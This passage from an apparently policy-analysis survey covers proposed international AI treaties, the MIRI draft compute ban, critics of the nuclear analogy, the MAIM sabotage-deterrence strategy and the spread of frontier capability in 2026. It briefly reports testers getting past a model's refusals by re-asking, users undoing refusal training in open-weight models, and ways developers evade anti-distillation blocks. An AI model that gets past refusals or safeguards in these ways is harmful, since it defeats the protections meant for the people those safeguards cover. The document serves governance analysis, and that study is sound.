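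Those institutes would also face national pressure. Tests that need deep access and security clearance may be possible only in the developer's home country, so governments would have to accept one another's results. An American institute would judge American models. China had no official safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, so it would need to create or appoint one to judge Chinese models. Each institute would know that a pause could give the other country the lead. A fixed compute limit avoids this problem because it leaves much less to judgement.

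### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The most detailed prohibition is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with exceptions for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not for particular owners.

A developer seeking a licence for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would first have to show an international technical body all its code and training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

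By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using files that are already on computers around the world. Scher and colleagues think governments can at least stop anyone from making large changes to the published models, which is why there is a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

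Owners would have to house any group of chips above the sixteen-H100 limit at a declared and monitored site. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners of larger groups could keep their chips and use them remotely, but might have to move them to a bigger data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all of these chips.

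The number sixteen comes from a calculation about how far someone could get in secret. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and reach half their top speed:

*16 chips × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second*

*10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week*

*10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years*

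With 16-bit numbers, both would take twice as long. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could pass 10²² FLOP without a licence, because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

The chip limit is weaker against further training of existing models. By the same calculation, sixteen chips would take only about ten weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit on such training. Someone could download a powerful model and illegally retrain it within a few months on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might have to reduce the chip limit to eight, which would double the time but also make the search for hidden chips harder.

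### Why the draft restricts research

Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed compute limit, and progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of seven, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. An entirely different approach to AI might need too little compute for the limits to restrict it.

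The draft therefore restricts work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on spreading training across unmonitored sites. It also restricts work on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international office would decide which projects governments should monitor and which they should prohibit. Nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

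Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a research ban because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. Officials could interview these people, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group working on an unusual approach might need only ordinary computers. The ban is meant to stop small, inventive projects like this, but the controls would work worst against them and best against large projects, which the chip rules would already catch.

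Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. When a magazine tried to publish an account of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government took it to court but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Knowledge about AI is harder to restrict than either, because companies and universities around the world already know the methods, and legal work on medicine may produce a better training technique.

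Scher and colleagues' hope of doing almost no damage outside AI seems optimistic, since they would stop the improvement of AI chips and they admit their definition of AI may be too broad. But their basic argument is sound. A treaty that limited compute and left research free would have to keep lowering its limits, until inspectors had to worry about home computers. Supporters of a lasting ban therefore have to accept either controls on researchers or, eventually, controls on nearly everyone with a computer.

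### Equal limits, unequal power

The training limits are the same for everyone, but the United States and China would control the agreement. A French company would need American and Chinese approval for a licensed training run, while an American company would need no approval from France. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, possibly including a good deal about their foreign competitors. The two governments could also amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, who would have the right to make suggestions and attend a conference every three years.

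Because the Executive Council approves challenge inspections only by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory, which no other country could do. Each could still monitor the other through its own intelligence services and the inspectors at declared sites, but this would be a serious gap because the two countries that manage the treaty are also the most likely to violate it.

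Other states might eventually join the council, though MIRI says membership may stay at two. Either way, the draft concedes one of the tiered model's main points, that the strongest states will accept limits only under an arrangement they control. But it keeps the principle that matters most to its supporters, that no government gets a right to build what others may not. That difference would matter in Washington and Beijing, but it would be hard to notice in a country with no frontier developers, because under either treaty foreign governments would decide what its companies could train.

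### Getting there in stages

Neither the United States nor China would sign such an agreement now, so Scher and colleagues describe a possible sequence of smaller steps. The two countries would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems every year and warn each other before major training runs. After testing verification methods together, they would negotiate binding limits and bring in other countries. During the halt, researchers would work on controlling superintelligence, which the world would build in the last stage.

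This ending makes the draft more like a long postponement than a permanent ban such as the one on chemical weapons. It might attract people who want superintelligence eventually, but it would also give each party a reason to prepare quietly for the day the limits end.

The early steps are modest and would be useful even if the later ones never happen. But they take time. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if it took effect soon, but they warn that better training methods could make it inadequate. A slow sequence of confidence-building measures might therefore lead to a treaty designed for an earlier generation of AI. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, such as after a crisis or a near miss, and that governments would then need a text ready.

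### The costs its authors admit

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would deny people the benefits of more capable AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, but much of a frontier developer's value lies in the better models investors expect it to build. Inspections could also expose trade secrets or military information. As a last resort, the other parties could attack the data centres of a country that kept breaking the rules.

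Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could abuse the system. An authority that knows where every large group of chips is, approves training runs and monitors researchers would be useful to a dictator. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That reply assumes superintelligence is both close and controllable, but elsewhere they argue that nobody knows how to control it. If superintelligence is a long way off, governments would have the new surveillance powers decades before the danger they were meant to prevent.

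Scher and colleagues also considered a more drastic agreement that would require destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke it might then need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against destroying the chips so that people could continue using existing models. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but a government that left or ignored it could return to frontier training much sooner.

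### The campaign in 2026

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a campaign group he founded. In a June 2026 article in the online magazine Persuasion, he urged the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an international ban. By then the American government had introduced voluntary reviews of new models and used export controls to keep foreigners from using some of Anthropic's models. Miotti considered these measures inadequate because they treat AI as a weapon that people control, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own aims.

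He compared his proposal to nuclear non-proliferation, which sceptics had also called unrealistic, and noted that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because deterrence may explain that record as well as any treaty does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts five states, and he rejects that kind of exemption for AI.

The campaign has unusually broad support. The call for a prohibition in late 2025 drew support from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to a Democratic president; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger of extinction and called for binding limits, up to and including a ban. But it is easier to support a ban in principle than a treaty like MIRI's,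 which would impose controls on researchers and allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

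## The case against both kinds of treaty

Critics of these treaties disagree with one another about what to do instead and why. Some think AI is the wrong kind of technology to control in this way. Others think governments can only delay its spread and should use the time to prepare. Two groups of strategists would rather rely on threats of sabotage or on a larger American lead. Several of these critics would still accept some limits.

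### A general-purpose technology, not a weapon

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, reject the comparison with nuclear weapons in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Their first argument is that AI has a wider range of uses. Nuclear technology matters in international politics mostly because of the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, and they expect even armed forces to use it largely for work such as supporting decisions. AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so might having more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate degrees like weapons.

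Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that anyone can keep AI from others. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China. They also think Chinese companies could eventually learn to make advanced chips themselves, partly because export controls give them a reason to try. Belfield, by contrast, expects the near-monopolies in chip production to last.

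Their last argument is that AI becomes more useful gradually, while even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. It therefore makes sense to draw a line between having a nuclear weapon and having none. But a treaty might permit a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP and ban one trained with slightly more, even though the two would be almost identical.

Horowitz and Kahn would build on institutions that already set safety standards, such as the American Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. This is stricter than it sounds, because the Food and Drug Administration keeps new drugs off the market until their makers show that they are safe and effective, and Trager and colleagues' certification scheme resembles the one for civil aviation. Someone could accept everything Horowitz and Kahn say about nuclear weapons and still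 want binding rules for AI developers.

The nuclear comparison has critics in different countries and political camps. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), a Peking University article whose title means roughly "getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy", traces the UN Secretary-General's 2023 call for an AI version of the IAEA to two Americans, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank in Virginia, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. In its view, countries compete over AI by building up the industries that supply it.

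These arguments work well against a treaty on AI in general, but most proposals cover only very large training runs. Hospitals and banks could keep using existing models under either kind of treaty. Future products would suffer more under a lower threshold, so the objection is stronger against the low limit proposed by Scher and colleagues than against Belfield's much higher one.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its builder a lasting advantage, in which case whether or not someone has it would matter as much as it does with nuclear weapons. They set this case aside because they consider the idea of superintelligence ambiguous and unproven. Supporters of a prohibition want a treaty for this very case, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely superintelligence is.

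Wide commercial use doesn't rule out a treaty either. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that American and Soviet companies competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements.

### Adapting instead of denying

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons. But she disputes that governments can keep such abilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She argues that training the best model in the world becomes more expensive every year, so a government that wants to watch the frontier has only a few huge projects to follow. Once a model has reached a given level of ability, however, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A government that wants to stop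 novices from engineering smallpox has to control every model that reaches the level of ability needed to help them.

She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology did not. If training efficiency triples every year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then produce it in a week or two.

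Toner would treat the period before a dangerous ability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help hospitals and power companies improve their computer security. She would also try to lengthen the buffer, for example by having companies keep their newest models private for a while and test early for dangerous abilities. She therefore favours some denial, as long as nobody expects it to last.

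The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more suspicious of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they made resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, their main answer to catastrophic risks. They warned that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they estimated that the public gets abilities equal to the frontier within a few months at most. To prevent this, a government would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and limit paid access to the rest. They expect such powers to keep growing, because each new technology would raise the same fears.

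Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption software as a historical example. The American government restricted its export, proposed compulsory access for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations reversed these policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders made better use of them than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

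The weakness of this position is that the buffer may be too short, as Toner admits. If dangerous abilities spread within months, hospitals would have only months to replace their old software, and developing a new vaccine usually takes longer than that. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little to improve resilience, which requires many agencies, legislators and companies to work together. A treaty that slowed the spread by even a year or two would therefore help people who wanted to adapt, as long as governments did not treat the delay as a solution.

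The case for adaptation is also mostly about misuse. Toner says her argument does not apply to limits on the frontier or to the danger of losing control of AI, where she has much less faith in adapting. She thinks chip controls can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement but could reduce the number of countries able to build a giant cluster. Her criticism seriously weakens the case for a treaty meant to keep AI from terrorists, but barely affects the case for one meant to prevent superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor do reject a treaty to prevent superintelligence, but only because they expect AI to develop more like earlier technologies. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that a change can arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier one.

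### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that fear could restrain the leading states without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because satellites would easily find the site and China would act before the programme succeeded.

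Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that starts a project to build superintelligence threatens its rival whether or not it can control the result, because losing control would endanger the rival and keeping it would give the country power over the rival. The rival therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If both countries understand this, neither has much reason to start one.

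Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of possible attacks, in order of escalation. Spies first find out what the other side is building. Hackers or bribed insiders then quietly spoil the training run, for instance by tampering with the data or making chips fail more often. If that doesn't work, the attacker can openly disable cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence would be difficult because a data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build.

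The threat deters only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. Each side also has to know what the other would attack, so that it doesn't mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Governments would also have to keep large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless states, which is the form of non-proliferation that Toner criticises.

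Critics focus on when a state is supposed to attack. Several, including Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the parallel with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and much of it happens in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's progress is harder to track than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

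Their own forecast makes the problem worse. They most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of copies of an AI system do all the research on their successors. They suggest that even a tenfold acceleration would compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a government that took three months to notice would have missed two and a half years' worth of progress.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage may not stop a project, because a developer with copies of its code and model could repair the damage and carry on. Governments might also protect their projects better over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

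Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would passively let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that governments will therefore consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the sensible course is to make the standoff as stable as possible. This is a good answer to people who find the idea reckless, but it doesn't solve the problem of observing what rivals are building. For that, the original strategy relies on inspections, possibly by AI systems that would examine a site and report only whether it was building something forbidden.

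A stable version of MAIM would thus need most of the parts of a treaty: an agreed definition of dangerous projects, inspectors and a promise not to fortify data centres. The main difference is that Hendrycks and colleagues start with the threat of force, while Scher and colleagues keep it as a last resort.

### Widening the lead before bargaining

Another group would negotiate with China, but only from a stronger position. The clearest advocate of this approach is Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire put the American lead at about eight months and argued that China would not accept real limits while it believed it could catch up. The United States sent technical experts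 to the only formal dialogue under Biden, in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

McGuire sees three ways to change this. The United States could relax its controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten both governments, or tighten the controls until China has more to gain from a deal. He recommends the third. He thinks closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then want a deal to limit American systems it could not match, and would keep its own promises for fear that superior American AI would detect any cheating.

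According to Defence Matters, McGuire also wants the United States to use the extra time to protect banks, hospitals and power grids before China has equally capable hacking tools. This applies Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer to a rival state.

*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reported in November that unnamed American policymakers wanted a lead of up to two years before negotiating, so that China would prefer an early deal to a worse one later. *America is still beating China in the AI race*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development, but he also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. His company, Anthropic, argues for such a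 lead at length in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, and it would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors fell behind.

The plan would take time, because a lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower makes no progress. Extending the lead from eight months to 18 would therefore take at least ten months, and extending it to 24 would take at least 16. McGuire himself says that AI models double in capability every four months, so they would be between about six and 16 times as capable when serious bargaining began. Someone who worries mainly about Chinese cyberattacks might accept this, but for anyone who worries about losing control of AI, the plan would improve the bargaining position by increasing the danger the bargain was meant to prevent.

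China also may not respond as McGuire expects. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He would instead use the threat of trade restrictions to obtain limits on both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues contradict McGuire more directly, because they expect a superpower facing a large disadvantage in AI to sabotage the leader. China has milder options too. It supplies rare earths for American missiles and components for American data centres, and NDTV reports that fear of losing them has made Washington cautious about tighter controls.

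American hawks disagree about what China wants. McGuire says its leaders are deeply sceptical of arms control and see it as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say China strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. Both expect China to break an agreement, but McGuire's account implies that it would refuse any serious offer, while Dodge and Hochberg's implies that it would accept quickly. An American proposal would help to show which is correct. The Center for American Progress (2026) urged the government to use its September talks with China to begin discussing how to slow AI development.

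### What exists in writing

The US and China have so far agreed on ways to talk about AI but not on any limits to training. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the US–China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI. The next meeting was due by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the fact sheet also promises a channel for communicating about AI incidents but does not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what either side would have to tell the other.

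The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a domestic arrangement with AI companies that provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, including monitoring of models during training. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and has no legal force. Mahmood suspects that it could serve as cover for companies that already want to spend less on computing. But outside auditors who watched training runs would do some of the work a treaty would require, and governments could learn from the experience.

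Other countries have gone a little further, though only in words. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), 22 states led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration during the UN General Assembly in September that AI must stay under human control. That same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

### What officials have only said

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. According to Rediff (2026), he added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi in more general terms, saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described was the best-known promise of the autumn, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks.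 Even a signed version would govern how armed forces use AI, not the training of new models.

American officials have been much clearer about what they oppose. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, wrote that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". Trump, who rejects "globalist regulation", called AI "almost completely good" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, though he said it had some bad elements and needed watching. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Sacks explained the reluctance to slow down by saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Sacks is also the source of the claim that China has already refused a slowdown, and he has an interest in presenting that refusal as settled.

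China's conduct suggests at least some concern about powerful models. Mahmood reports that its intelligence chief has described AI as a serious threat to Communist Party rule. In July 2026, MacCarthy wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and approving their users, while the United States was using export controls to decide who could use American ones. Each government feared that the other would use its models for cyberattacks. Both were therefore starting to restrict access to frontier AI on their own. This might make a tiered treaty easier to draft, but it does not slow training.

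It is hard to tell whether the United States is pursuing McGuire's strategy. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that it would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but it has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors. Bonnie Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, accused the administration of claiming to lead the race while helping China catch up. In December, the Hindustan Times opinion column *The Jensen Huang Panic* cited a Reuters report that stricter controls on chips and on copying American models had slowed Chinese progress within weeks. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, but judged a middle path more likely than either.

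## How fast frontier capability spreads

Both kinds of treaty would work better if frontier capabilities spread slowly. A tiered treaty has to keep frontier AI from the lower tier for long enough to justify the effort. A total prohibition bans large training runs, but it also has to stop people from reaching the forbidden capability with small ones. In 2026, the closest followers were about four to eight months behind the leading American companies, depending on who measured and how.

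### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared the models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day in that period, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This method sets a low bar for open models, because one counts as level with a closed model if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the test results. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

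The open models were also 8 points behind on average. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal almost seven months of progress.

The true lag may be even longer. Epoch suspects that open developers tune their models to public tests, and closed companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong article *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often rent an open model from an outside company and may get a degraded copy.

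*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. A complete attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

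Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks. It isn't clear that the lag has kept shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

Estimates for China as a whole include its closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the lag at about eight months. It used 16 sets of test questions, some unpublished, and estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had about twelve times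 DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

Other measurements make the gap look smaller. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind, although the company estimated three to six, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. This is more an objection to CAISI's claim that the gap is widening than to its eight-month estimate. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). But a lead of a few percent can represent months of work, and the unpublished tests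 are harder for developers to prepare for, so seven or eight months is the better estimate of how far China is behind.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders passed the level that the followers have now reached. The followers may need more or less time than that to reach today's best models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, it matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60. AISI likewise warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon match two American models that had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability that April.

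### Rising algorithmic efficiency

Papers and job changes spread better training methods, so a follower can reach an old frontier with fewer chips than the leader needed.

Researchers disagree widely about the speed. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had fallen about threefold a year since 2012. In December 2025, Epoch estimated the fall at about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. That same month, an analysis from MIRI estimated that the compute needed to reproduce an ability someone has already demonstrated falls between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. This "catch-up" progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because the follower knows that the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader's model.

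The choice of estimate matters a great deal for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor *g* every year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is:

*years = log 100 ÷ log g*

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
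| 6x | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16x | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10²² |

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, governments could keep up by revising a threshold every year or so. If it falls 60x a year, then after two years the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could reproduce the capability in about three weeks of training, compared with 22 years at the 3x rate. Both training times assume the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed.

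In Epoch's data, models with similar capability scores can differ greatly in training compute. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after using an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed in December with almost the same score and an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth as much. The gap is a poor measure of how much efficiency improved in those five months, because Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative and Grok 4 was probably an inefficient model. GPT-5, released a month later, scored higher with perhaps an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models. But a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped Grok 4 and GPT-5 and allowed DeepSeek-V3.2.

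A cap on training might itself slow these gains. Some methods help mainly at large scale, so developers who can't run large experiments may never discover them or see why they matter. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) attributed most of the past gain they could explain to changes whose benefit grows with compute, and concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. A cap would also reduce the profit from AI research and leave followers without new frontier models to learn from. The estimates in the table come from years when the largest training runs kept growing, so they probably overstate progress under a strict and lasting ban.

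However, developers who can't get more compute have a strong reason to use what they have more efficiently. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the company's claim holds up, a limit on compute alone might push researchers to find methods that make the limit obsolete.

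### Open-weight release

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI notes that users with the parameters can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

These models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In August 2025, Epoch had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

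Open release is nevertheless one of the easier channels for a treaty to close, because it depends on decisions by a small number of developers. The difficulty is political, because many of the strongest open models come from China and a treaty that China did not join would leave this channel open.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers (ideally with the reasoning behind them) and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower pays mostly for the answers because the leader has already paid to discover the ability. For this step, the follower needs accounts with the leader's service but no forbidden chips.

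The Business Times reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, so they have a commercial interest in the accusation.

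Both American companies have been blocking distillation more aggressively since September. Chinese developers say that American models now give users suspected of distillation shallower answers or pass their questions to a weaker model. One Chinese researcher believes that some models also use unusual words that leave a statistical fingerprint. SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, relaying reporting by the technology site The Information, describes how Chinese companies have adapted. For example, a developer may ask an American model to criticise answers from the developer's own model, then train that model on the corrections and repeat the process.

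A source told The Information that people inside DeepSeek believed the company was three to six months behind the best American model and expected the gap to grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. This is an anonymous account of an internal guess, but DeepSeek is well placed to make it. If the guess is right, distillation saves followers three to six months, and without it they would still be less than a year behind.

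Distillation also seems to copy some abilities better than others. In July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense, because a developer can copy only from questions that it thinks to ask and that the stronger model answers, and American companies train their models to refuse many requests for help with hacking.

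### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's parameters (also called its weights) gets its full capability at once and needs only enough chips to run it. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 3 terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

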